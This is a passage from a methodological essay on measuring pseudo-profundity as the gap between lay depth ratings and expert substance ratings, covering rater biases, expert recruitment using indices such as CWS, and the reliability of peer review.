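Lay ratings of quality or liking don't distinguish texts that impress people from texts that please them. A reader can enjoy a clear story without thinking it is deep, even if a critic would find little in it. Suppose lay readers give a pleasant, plainly written essay about commuting +2 for quality but −1 for depth, and experts give it −1 for substance. If L is the quality rating, the gap is 3, and the essay looks badly pseudo-profound. If L is the depth rating, the gap is 0, which is right, since nobody thought the essay was deep.

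Motivational quotations also get their apparent depth from what they leave unclear, even though they are easy to read. In the experiments by Turpin and colleagues, they got high ratings for profundity, averaging between 3.64 and 3.75. "A wet person does not fear the rain," for example, doesn't state its lesson, so readers have to supply one. If experts thought that the lesson was trivial, a positive gap would be the right result.

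Asking about depth only partly solves the problem. Participants in the poetry experiment rated fourteen qualities, including "profound", and the ChatGPT poems scored higher on all of them except originality. The average correlation between the fourteen ratings was 0.77, so participants who liked a poem tended to give it high marks for almost everything. The lay panel should probably rate only depth, using a definition of "deep" like the one Pennycook and colleagues gave for "profound".

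After rating the depth of every text, panelists could also say how well they could explain each one to someone else. The question has to wait until then because asking people to reflect on pseudo-profound statements lowers their ratings of them. If panelists rate a text as deep but say they can't explain it, obscurity is the more likely reason for the rating. People tend to overestimate how much they understand, so the answers would help to interpret L but shouldn't be used to adjust it.

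### Length and references

Lay readers also favour long answers with many references. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from members of the public who put questions to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. The researchers estimated how each feature of an answer was associated with its chance of winning. The coefficients were 0.33 for length and 0.21 for the number of citations, where a positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature won more often.

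In about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient linking citations to votes was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. *OmniScientist* (2025) reports an even stronger preference for citations in votes on literature reviews, where having clearly more citations almost determined which review won.

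Researchers seem harder to impress. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar contest in which researchers voted on answers to questions about the scientific literature.

| Feature of the answer | Public (Search Arena) | Researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Number of citations | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.15 (includes contradicting ones) |

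The gap relies on this pattern, in which irrelevant references count in a text's favour among the public and against it among researchers. But the two contests differed in their questions as well as their voters, and Zhao and colleagues had removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points from the answers. A later analysis of the researchers' votes, *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), found that they preferred answers with fewer citations overall and that length had no significant effect. The two analyses disagree about whether more citations slightly help or slightly hurt an answer with researchers, but neither finds a large benefit.

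In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) examined the comments and scores of three people who evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds. The evaluators tended to be more satisfied with dense answers and to find answers with many references more credible, even when the references were poor. They also confused the criteria, sometimes judging depth when asked about correctness, or the reverse. This is another reason to give the lay panel only one question. But all three evaluators were academics on the research team, so their habits may not be typical.

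### What readers believe about the author

Readers rate the same text differently depending on who they think wrote it. In the poetry experiment, some participants were told that a professional poet wrote all the poems, and others that AI did. Those who believed that AI had written the poems rated their overall quality 0.81 points lower. This gap is nearly as large as the one between the ratings of the ChatGPT poems and the human ones.

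Sears and Weisberg likewise labeled each story for readers, not always accurately, and stories labeled "human" got higher ratings whether or not a human had written them. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes the same effect in another experiment. These effects concern quality and enjoyment, but labels would almost certainly affect ratings of depth too if the guru effect depends on trust in the author.

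The lay panel should not know who wrote a text, where it appeared, or whether a language model produced it, because the score is meant to describe the text itself. Blinding the panel removes the part of the guru effect that comes from an author's reputation, so an obscure page by a famous philosopher may impress people much less without his name on it. Researchers who want to know how much the name adds can show the page with the name to a separate panel.

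Panelists may still guess the source, though probably not very well. Participants in the poetry experiment guessed correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Readers in the Villanova study correctly picked the human story from a pair about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in another, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Experience with AI systems helped them, but familiarity with fiction didn't.

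It would be useful to ask panelists for their guess after they finish rating, but not to discard everyone who guesses correctly, because a guess may result from a rating rather than influence it. In the poetry experiment, people seem to have taken their liking for a poem as a sign that a human wrote it.

### Rules for the lay panel

Lay panelists can't have training in the text's subject, which rules out students partway through a degree in it. General education probably matters much less. In one sample of about 1,000 people, those who did better on a short science quiz were not reliably better at resisting nonsense physics. The quiz was easy (one question was whether the centre of the Earth is very hot), but it covered roughly the general knowledge that an educated lay reader has. Anyone who recognises the text should also drop out, because hiding the author's name won't work for them.

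A panel's ratings can depend a lot on what else it reads. Turpin and colleagues had students rate the titles alone, without the images. The nonsense titles averaged 2.80 in the first experiment, where students rated no other titles, and 3.49 in the second, where half of the titles were plain. That difference of 0.69 is about twice what the nonsense titles added to the images' ratings. Different students took part in each experiment, but the contrast with the plain titles is the most obvious explanation.

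The panel also has to be large, because individual lay ratings can vary widely. Oliveira and colleagues mention one answer about a train journey to which three evaluators gave the lowest, the middle and the highest score for relevance. A standard formula shows how averaging helps. Let ρ be the correlation between two panelists' ratings across a set of texts, and k the number of panelists. The expected correlation between the panel's mean ratings and those of another panel of the same kind is then

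R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

To reach an R of 0.8, a panel needs 4 people if ρ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.3, 36 if it is 0.1, and 76 if it is 0.05.

This shows whether a panel can rank texts consistently, but the mean for a single text may still be imprecise. In the 2015 neuroscience experiments, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 on a scale from −3 to +3. If depth ratings vary as much, the 95% margin of error for L is about 1.8 points with 4 readers, 0.6 with 36 and 0.4 with 76. The strategy memo in the earlier example got an L of 1.5 from 4 readers, which is within the margin of error, so their ratings don't establish that lay readers in general find it deep.

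Detecting the effect of irrelevant material takes still more readers. If it raises ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, as the pooled neuroscience experiments suggest, researchers would need about 250 readers for each version of a text to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. Adding readers reduces only random error. If they are all undergraduates at one university, as in the first three experiments by Turpin and colleagues, a larger panel gives a more precise estimate of what impresses those undergraduates, but not necessarily of what impresses other lay readers.

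## Who counts as an expert, and how to find comparable ones in different fields

The gap is a useful measure only if the experts can recognise substance, so a weak panel makes the score meaningless. Comparing gaps across fields is harder, because the panels must also be about equally good at judging texts in their own fields.

Eriksson (2012) needed comparable raters from many disciplines for the single experiment in *The nonsense math effect*. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science in mid-career and suspected that people there were too easily impressed by mathematics.

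### What a meaningless equation did

Eriksson recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. They read the abstracts of two well-cited papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a prison record affects job seekers, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, picked at random, that described a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. He had adapted it from a paper on reaction times, and it had nothing to do with either abstract.

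The table shows how much higher people rated the abstract with the equation than the one without it. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard deviations.

| Field of degree | Participants | Advantage of the equation | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | ±4.6 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | ±8.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | ±4.6 |
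| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | ±8.5 |

The equation impressed people with degrees in the humanities, social science and education, but not those with technical degrees. The result for medicine is too uncertain to interpret because only 16 people had medical degrees.

Both abstracts came from social science, so the people whose degrees were closest to the topic were among those misled by the equation. An expert on a text's topic may therefore still be a layperson about the equations or jargon that decorate it. The neuroscience experts in the 2008 experiment, mostly graduate students, resisted neuroscience language better than the novices did, but that language came from their own field.

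In that experiment, circularity cancelled out of the gap because both panels noticed it. An irrelevant equation will also cancel out if it impresses both panels equally, so the expert panel for a sociology essay with an equation needs people who know both the sociology and the mathematics. If there are too few, a mathematician could write a short note on what the equation contributes, for the sociologists to read before they rate the essay. The lay panel shouldn't see the note, since its ratings are meant to show how the essay looks to people who can't check the equation.

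Eriksson's sample had weaknesses that matter for any expert panel. Participants reported their own degrees, and 88% reported a master's rather than a doctorate. The fields were also very broad: a historian and a sociologist both count as "humanities, social science", though the historian may know no more about foragers than an engineer does. Eriksson notes that he didn't test whether mathematical training was what protected the technical group, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

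### Credentials, experience and reputation

Credentials are the easiest criterion to use, since most fields award degrees or licences that a researcher can verify. But they show only that someone once completed some training, often in a much broader subject than the text's, and unverified credentials may not show even that.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) tested self-declared experts on a task with correct answers. The study's main purpose was to compare people with language models as research assistants. Each participant read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" referred to a group, to one particular person, or to nobody in particular, as in "any expert worth their salt".

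| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers who claimed expertise in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other online workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Students chosen for doing well in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Claiming expertise made no difference. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site's label "English language" didn't make clear that it meant linguistics, and doesn't conclude that linguistics is useless for the task. The seven students, whose first language was not English, did better than the online workers, but with so few students the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Two of them had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped with this pronoun.

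Some of the online workers were good at the task, but their self-descriptions didn't show which ones. Hartmann later dropped inattentive participants and kept the more accurate half of the rest. This left 20 people, 18 of them online workers, with an average accuracy of 78.5%. That figure slightly overstates their ability, because Hartmann selected them partly on the same answers, and some will just have been lucky. A qualifying test for experts should therefore use different texts from the ones they will rate.

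Experience is another obvious criterion, but not a very good one. In Eriksson's experiment, people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. Scores on a measure of how expertly they judged did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. Experience gives people a chance to learn, but they may not take it, or their work may not teach them what the test measures.

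Peer nomination uses knowledge that an outside researcher doesn't have. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe it as the most common way to define experts in studies of professionals at work. Firefighters, for example, may say that a fire would have spread less if a different captain had been in charge. Kahneman and Klein add that a consensus among colleagues should be backed by evidence that it reflects success in the job. Firefighters can use the damage a fire did as evidence, but literary critics who agree that a colleague is brilliant have nothing comparable.

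In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler count superior, repeatable performance as part of expertise, but note that some researchers rely on credentials or reputation instead. Panelists chosen this way are well regarded, but researchers still have to check whether they are good judges.

### Measuring how well someone judges

The most direct way to find out is to compare a candidate's judgements with the correct answers. As *Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out, fields that need experts seldom have such answers, which is why they need experts in the first place. Weiss and Shanteau proposed a way round this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argue that good judges must at least do two things, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond similarly to similar ones. Their index, named CWS after Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau, divides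 one by the other:

CWS = discrimination ÷ inconsistency

To use it on an expert panel, a researcher could have each candidate rate several texts twice, some weeks apart. Discrimination is then the variation between a candidate's average ratings of different texts, and inconsistency is the variation between the two ratings of the same text. With *k* texts that each get two ratings, the formulas are

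discrimination = 2 × (sum of squared differences between each text's mean and the overall mean) ÷ (k − 1)

inconsistency = (sum of squared differences between the two ratings of each text) ÷ 2k

This is the same calculation as the F-ratio in an analysis of variance, so someone who rates texts at random should score around 1. In the invented example below, three candidates rate four texts for substance from −3 to +3. Texts 1 and 2 are sound, texts 3 and 4 are hollow, and texts 2 and 4 contain equations.

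| Candidate | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 | 12.2 | 0.25 | 49 |
| Ben | 2, −1 | 1, 2 | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 2.2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Clara | −2, −2 | 3, 3 | −2, −3 | 3, 2 | 16.8 | 0.25 | 67 |

Anna separates the sound texts from the hollow ones and hardly changes her mind. Ben's ratings vary so much that the differences between texts could be chance, and the index rightly gives him a low score. Clara gets the highest score of the three, but she is only responding to equations. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a good judge will get a high score, but so will anyone who consistently responds to an irrelevant feature. The index can therefore exclude people like Ben but not people like Clara, who are the greater danger to a measure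 of pseudo-profundity.

Weiss and colleagues also tested the index on tasks with known answers. They ranked 20 students by CWS on mental arithmetic and 12 experienced golfers by CWS on putting, then compared these rankings with rankings by accuracy. The correlations were 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf, which is respectable for an index that doesn't use the right answer or the position of the target. But ranking people by how close they came to the group's average did better, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89.

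That result supports choosing experts who agree with their colleagues, but only for tasks that most people do reasonably well. Weiss and colleagues warn that people can agree on poor answers. In a field where an empty style is fashionable, choosing experts this way would favor candidates who admire it.

Weiss and colleagues restrict the index to judgements that people can sensibly repeat, and a critic who remembers giving an essay a 2 will probably give it a 2 again. Waiting some weeks between ratings reduces this problem, as does having candidates rate a fairly large number of texts.

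A single kind of test may also measure expertise better in some fields than in others. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, point out that choosing good moves may be enough to measure expertise in chess, whereas musical expertise includes sight-reading, improvising and playing from memory, and a musician can be strong in one and weak in another. Literary criticism is probably more like music, because an excellent editor of Renaissance manuscripts may be a mediocre judge of an essay about metaphor.

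### Near and deep experts

Choosing experts also means deciding how closely their own work should match the text. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared two levels of closeness in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*. They had people with advanced degrees judge AI-written reports answering research questions, mostly in computer science, and measured how often these judgements agreed with a language model's judgements of the same reports.

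Four "near experts" chose existing questions within or near their field, while five "deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately. Each person rated the reports on four qualities, and the average of those ratings favoured the same report as a language model's scores in 66.7% of near-expert comparisons and 58.7% of deep-expert ones. Hwang and colleagues conclude that a language model judges more like a near expert than a deep one.

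The evidence for this is thin. One condition had 60 comparisons and the other had 75, so the margin of error on the 8-point difference is about 16 points, even if every comparison counts as independent. The deep-expert condition also used different questions, an extra judge and one different AI system. On one quality, relevance to the question, the deep experts agreed with the model more often than the near experts did (54.7% against 43.3%).

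In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed the judges cases in which they had disagreed with the model about relevance, along with the model's reasons. Near and deep experts kept their own answers about equally often. When they didn't, near experts were more likely to switch to the model's answer, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Near experts may therefore be easier to talk out of a judgement. Panelists should submit their ratings before they see anyone else's, especially when the panel knows the topic only moderately well.

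Deep experts can also notice errors that others miss. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had scientists assess a language model's answers to questions about papers they had written themselves. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before using it. Both the scientist and the developer of the question-answering system thought the answer was incomplete, but only the scientist saw that it also misrepresented the order of the tests.

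The scientists also missed some problems, particularly subtle fabrications and faulty citations, and a list of common errors seemed to help them find more. Expert panelists might likewise benefit from a reminder to consider separately whether a text is clear, defensible and nontrivial before giving it a single rating.

Comparisons between fields need panels whose expertise matches their texts equally closely. If a Keats scholar rates an essay on Keats, but an algebraist with a general interest in prime numbers rates a paper on a specialised problem about them, the comparison is unfair because only the gap for the essay reflects deep expertise.

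### Choosing experts from the outside

Whoever assembles the panels will be a novice in most of the fields involved. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) discusses how novices can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. He defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about the subject than the vast majority of people. An expert must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms and be able to use that knowledge to answer new questions. Someone who fits this definition is an expert in the objective sense, while a "reputational" expert is someone widely believed to be one.

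The philosopher John Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman thinks a novice can sometimes do better, and compares the novice to a juror hearing two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Similarly, someone who can't follow a paper in number theory can check whether a candidate expert has a doctorate in the subject and has published on it recently. These checks show only that the candidate had the opportunity to learn the subject.

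Other experts can assess a candidate in more depth. Goldman describes how scientists assess each other by "calibration", a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's opinions with her own. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already assessed directly. Peer nomination lets a researcher use these assessments. But both kinds of calibration start from the scientist's own opinions, so nominators will tend to recommend people who agree with them.

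A researcher also cannot rely on the number of nominations alone. Goldman criticises the idea that novices should side with the larger number of experts. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that doing so is often a mistake, but rejects Goldman's underlying principle about experts whose opinions are not independent. Five nominations from one department may therefore be stronger evidence of expertise than one, but they are surely weaker evidence than five from people who have never worked together.

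*No Trespassing!* argues that philosophers should abandon the problem of how novices choose between experts. The researcher's task is a little easier than the one Goldman sets the novice. She only has to find several people who are competent to judge a text, and she can do this before any of them has read it, whereas the novice has to decide which of two experts is right.

Even this may be very hard in some fields. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, uses the term "cognitive island" for a field in which only experts can recognise other experts. A field is an island if it has no test of expertise that outsiders can use, and no link to another field that has one. He considers morality and aesthetics plausible candidates.

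Number theory isn't an island by this definition, even though few outsiders can read it. If someone claims to have factored a huge number, anybody with a computer can check by multiplying the factors together. Outsiders can also test medicine by seeing whether patients recover, although many recover or die whatever the doctor does.

Outsiders have few ways to check whether a literary critic is an expert. If a critic attributes an unsigned poem to a particular author, outsiders can see that the critic was right if someone later finds the manuscript. But this tests skill at attribution, and a critic can have that skill without being a good judge of whether an essay on the poem says anything.

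Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be used on an island, but he warns of what he calls runaway echo chambers. Novices use their own poor judgement to pick an expert, and if they pick a bad one, that expert directs them to others who are just as bad. A researcher who starts with one prominent critic and follows his recommendations runs this risk, and the panel might agree so well that nothing looks wrong. Starting from several unconnected critics reduces the risk, because a bad starting point then affects only part of the panel.

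### Can a mathematician and a critic be equally expert?

Even a careful researcher may find that experts in one field are better judges than experts in another. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that competence depends on the task and the field as well as on the person. He suggests that psychologists reached conflicting conclusions about experts because they studied different kinds. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied professions that judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychology, while cognition researchers had mostly studied fields like physics. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use features of the task to explain why experts' skill differs between fields.

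According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of Shanteau's findings, mathematicians, physicists, astronomers, chess masters and livestock judges were among those who performed well. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and college admissions officers performed poorly despite their experience. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared in both groups because they were good at some parts of their work and not at others. Neither group included literary critics.

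According to Kahneman and Klein, people develop reliable intuitions only if their environment contains dependable clues and they get enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Feedback can also mislead. They repeat a story about an early 20th-century physician who felt patients' tongues to check his hunches about who was about to develop typhoid. His hunches kept proving correct because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them.

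A number theorist who publishes a bad proof can expect someone to find the error. A critic who praises an empty essay may never hear that he was wrong, and the feedback he does get comes mainly from other critics. If they admire the essay too, he learns to trust a judgement he should doubt. Feedback in medicine falls somewhere in between and varies a great deal. Robinson et al. (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, note that emergency doctors get relatively little feedback about outcomes.

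Kahneman and Klein, however, are concerned with quick, intuitive judgements, whereas an expert panelist can reread a text and look things up. A critic can check whether a poem contains what an essay claims to find there. Slow reading may therefore make up for some of the missing feedback. But the panel also has to judge whether an observation about a poem is trivial, and a critic can't look that up.

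So a number theorist and a critic can hold equal standing in their fields, but they probably can't judge substance equally well. The model from earlier shows how this affects the gap. It assumed that expert ratings follow substance perfectly and ignore ornament. Now let *c* be how strongly expert ratings follow substance (S) and *d* how strongly they follow the look of depth (A):

E = cS + dA

L = aS + bA

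G = L − E = (b − d)A − (c − a)S

Suppose two texts, one in each field, are equally hollow and look equally deep (S = −2, A = 3). Lay readers respond to both the same way (a = 0.2, b = 0.6), so L is 1.4 for both. The number theorists are perfect judges (c = 1, d = 0), so E is −2 and the gap is 3.4. The critics follow substance half as strongly and are somewhat impressed by appearances (c = 0.5, d = 0.3), so E is −0.1 and the gap is 1.5.

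These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error doesn't depend on them. For a text that looks deep and isn't, worse experts make the gap smaller. A comparison between fields will therefore tend to understate pseudo-profundity in fields where feedback is poor, which may well be where it is most common. If essays in literary criticism had a smaller average gap than papers in number theory, this wouldn't show that the essays were less pseudo-profound. A larger average gap would be more informative, as long as the critics didn't just rate more harshly than the number theorists and lay readers were equally easy to impress in both subjects.

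### A recruitment protocol

No single criterion is good enough, but the criteria fail in different ways, so it makes sense to require candidates to meet several. The following procedure can be the same in every field.

1. Define the subject of the text narrowly, and list any technical material in it that might be ornament, such as equations, statistics or terms from another discipline. The panel must include people who understand that material, or receive a note from someone who does.
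2. Require the training that the field itself expects of a specialist, along with recent work on the narrow subject. Check both instead of taking the candidate's word for them.
3. Ask for nominations from at least three people who have not trained or worked together. They should know the subject of the text but not see the text itself.
4. Have candidates rate eight other texts twice, three weeks apart. Accept only those with a CWS above 3.5, which someone giving marks at random would exceed about one time in twenty.
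5. Plant a serious fault in some of the eight texts, and reject candidates who miss most of these faults. This is the protection against people like Clara, who judge consistently by the wrong feature. Anchor texts, whose standing is known in advance, can serve the same purpose.
6. Exclude anyone with a conflict of interest.
7. Give all panelists the same question and the same amount of time per page, and collect their ratings before they discuss the text.
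8. Publish how many candidates dropped out at each step, in each field.

The details have to differ between fields. These are some possible equivalents:

| | Number theory | Clinical medicine | Literary criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Doctorate in number theory | Specialist qualification that covers the condition | Doctorate on the period or author |
| Recent work | Refereed paper on related problems | Regular treatment of such patients | Refereed article or scholarly edition |
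| Planted fault | A proof with an invalid step | A recommendation that the cited trial doesn't support | A reading that the poem's own words contradict |
| Likely conflict | Working on the same unsolved problem | Payments from the maker of a drug | A public quarrel or friendship with the author |

The conflict-of-interest rule should exclude the text's author, the author's recent collaborators, students and supervisors, anyone with money at stake, and anyone whose work the text praises or attacks at length. Expert panelists, like lay ones, should guess the author after rating, because a specialist may recognise the argument even without a name on it.

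A strict rule against experts with a stake in the topic would often exclude the people who know it best. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, scientists could spot subtle errors because the answers were about their own papers, but an author may also resent an answer that makes his paper sound unimportant. In a small specialism, the rule could exclude every deep expert and leave only near ones. To keep the comparison fair, the researcher would then have to use near experts in the other fields too, even where deep ones were available.

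The protocol equalises how researchers select experts, but the experts will still differ. Eight test texts cover only part of what a critic or a doctor does. Researchers also can't make the planted faults equally hard to find in every field, because there is no common scale for comparing how obvious an invalid step in a proof is with how obvious a misreading of a poem is. The experts who agree to take part may also be atypical, perhaps because the busiest specialists refuse.

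Experts' daily work also affects how they use a rating scale. Brauer et al. (2004) found that experts who weigh many features together to make overall judgements tend to give more extreme ratings than experts who mainly explain individual features. A critic who reviews books might therefore use the ends of the scale more than a critic who teaches, even if they think equally well of a text. A researcher can see this difference in the ratings and try to correct for it. Poor feedback is much harder to detect, because experts who have all learned the wrong lesson can be as consistent and agree as closely as experts who have learned the right one.

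## What to do when the experts disagree

Even carefully recruited experts will disagree about some texts. The gap uses only the mean of their ratings, so its usefulness depends on how much they disagree and why.

### How much experts disagree

The closest evidence comes from peer review, in which specialists rate manuscripts and grant applications from their own field. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average reliability of a single review was 0.34, so about a third of the variation in ratings came from differences between manuscripts and the rest from disagreement between reviewers. The true reliability may be even lower. Large studies found less agreement than small ones, probably because small studies get published mainly when they find high agreement.

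Agreement about grant applications is usually lower. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, analyzed reviews by 412 scientists of 48 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with about 26 reviewers per proposal. They estimate that the mean of three reviews has a reliability of 0.2, and that twelve reviews are needed to reach 0.5.

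The formula given earlier for lay panels also shows how many experts a panel would need for a reliability of 0.8.

| Texts | Reliability of one rating | Experts needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal manuscripts | 0.34 | 8 |
| Norwegian grant applications | 0.18 to 0.29 | 10 to 19 |
| NIH grant proposals | about 0.08 | 48 |

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), 43 reviewers rated 25 applications and showed no agreement about their quality. But reliability depends on the texts as well as the experts. If all the applications are good, the differences between them are small and disagreement between reviewers obscures them. Of the four funders, one of the Norwegian ones had the smallest disagreements between reviewers, averaging about half a point on a seven-point scale, but its ratings were the least reliable because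 all its applications got similar scores. The same experts' ratings would probably be much more reliable for a set of texts that ranged from random sentences to respected essays.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European research programme, found that reviewers' independent ratings of proposals were generally very close. It suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason, so close ratings don't necessarily show that the reviewers could tell better proposals from worse ones.

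In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tested how disagreement affects decisions by sending 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. If both had accepted papers at random, at the conference's usual rate, they would have differed on about 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees differed on 23%.

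Reviewers agree more easily that a text is bad than that it is good. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81–82% of the weaker applications, but only 33–35% of the best ones. But their scores were further apart for the weaker applications. So experts may well agree that an essay is hollow but differ a lot over how low to rate it, and the gap between expert and lay ratings depends on those scores.

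Experts also disagree with their own earlier ratings. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had rated business proposals based on patents. When experts rated some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% were a point higher and 25% were a point lower. All three percentages are multiples of an eighth, so they may come from very few scores. The study mainly measured how well a language model could imitate each expert, and it doesn't report how closely the experts agreed with one another.

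### What different fields call excellent

The sociologist Michèle Lamont studied twelve American panels that award grants and fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. In *How Professors Think* (2009), she describes large differences between disciplines. Historians mostly agreed on what good work looks like, and valued careful craftsmanship with sources. Economists also mostly agreed, and thought the quality of a proposal was fairly obvious. Literary scholars disagreed about whether excellence is in the work or evaluators decide it among themselves. Philosophers tended to think that only philosophers could judge philosophy.

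Studies don't consistently find that reliability is lowest in the humanities. Bornmann and colleagues found no effect of discipline on agreement about manuscripts, but their studies came from the sciences, economics and law rather than the humanities. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites a reliability of 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences combined, and 0.19 for the sciences. In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) studied 23,414 ratings at the Austrian Science Fund and found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. But in Norway, Hesselberg and colleagues found the most disagreement in the humanities and the least in mathematics and the natural sciences.

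The Norwegian study measured how far ratings fell from the average for the same application, while the Austrian study compared disagreement between reviewers with the differences between applications. The humanities could therefore have both larger disagreements and higher reliability if their applications also varied more in quality.

Neither measure shows why the experts disagree. Two historians may rate a proposal differently because one read it carelessly, and two literary scholars may differ by the same amount because they have incompatible ideas of what criticism is for.

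### Two essays with the same gap

Suppose six experts rate two essays for substance, and lay readers give both the same rating for depth. Both scales run from 1 to 7 here instead of −3 to +3, to avoid negative ratings. This change doesn't affect the gap.

| Essay | Expert ratings | E | L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The experts agree that essay B has moderate substance, so a gap of 1 describes it well. The same gap doesn't match any expert's rating of essay A, which is about Louis Althusser, the philosopher whose work Cohen classed as bullshit. Three of its raters admire Althusser, and the other three are analytic Marxists who share Cohen's view. The gap is −1 for the admirers, who think the essay has more substance than its apparent depth suggests. For the analytic Marxists it is +3, which makes the essay badly pseudo-profound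 by their ratings.

Recruiting more experts would make the mean expert rating, E, more misleading. With 30 experts from each school, and each school rating as before, E would still be 4, but its 95% margin of error would fall from 2.3 points to 0.5. E would look precise even though none of the 60 experts had given a rating between 3 and 5.

But six ratings are too few to establish that the schools are responsible. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six experts give the high ratings, and two of them divide the experts exactly by school. So if school had nothing to do with the ratings, an exact split by school would still happen one time in ten. With four experts from each school, it would happen about 3% of the time. This calculation also assumes that the researcher recorded each expert's school before seeing the ratings, because any panel that disagrees can be divided into a high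 group and a low group afterwards.

### Four causes and their remedies

Experts can disagree for at least four reasons, and the remedy for one may be useless or harmful for another.

| Cause | Sign of it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Ratings scatter, and experts change their own on a second reading | More raters |
| Severity | Some experts rate every text low | Adjustment |
| Different sub-specialties | Experts' comments concern different parts of the text | Closer matching |
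| Rival schools | Ratings form camps that match the experts' allegiances | No averaging |

#### Random error

An expert may be tired, skip a paragraph or hesitate between two ratings. Such errors tend to cancel out, but not in a very small panel. If five experts' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the 95% margin of error for E is

2.78 × 1.5 ÷ √5 ≈ 1.9

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five ratings give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If E is 4, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6. A large lay panel hardly helps, because the margin of error for the gap is still about 2 even if the margin for L is only 0.6. With the same standard deviation, twelve experts would reduce the margin for E to just below 1 point, and nearly 40 would reduce it to 0.5.

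Another reason to collect the ratings before any discussion is that experts who discuss a text until they agree may reach a consensus that another panel would not share. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an apparent case of this, in which researchers ran several review panels on NIH applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After discussion it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05.

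#### Severity

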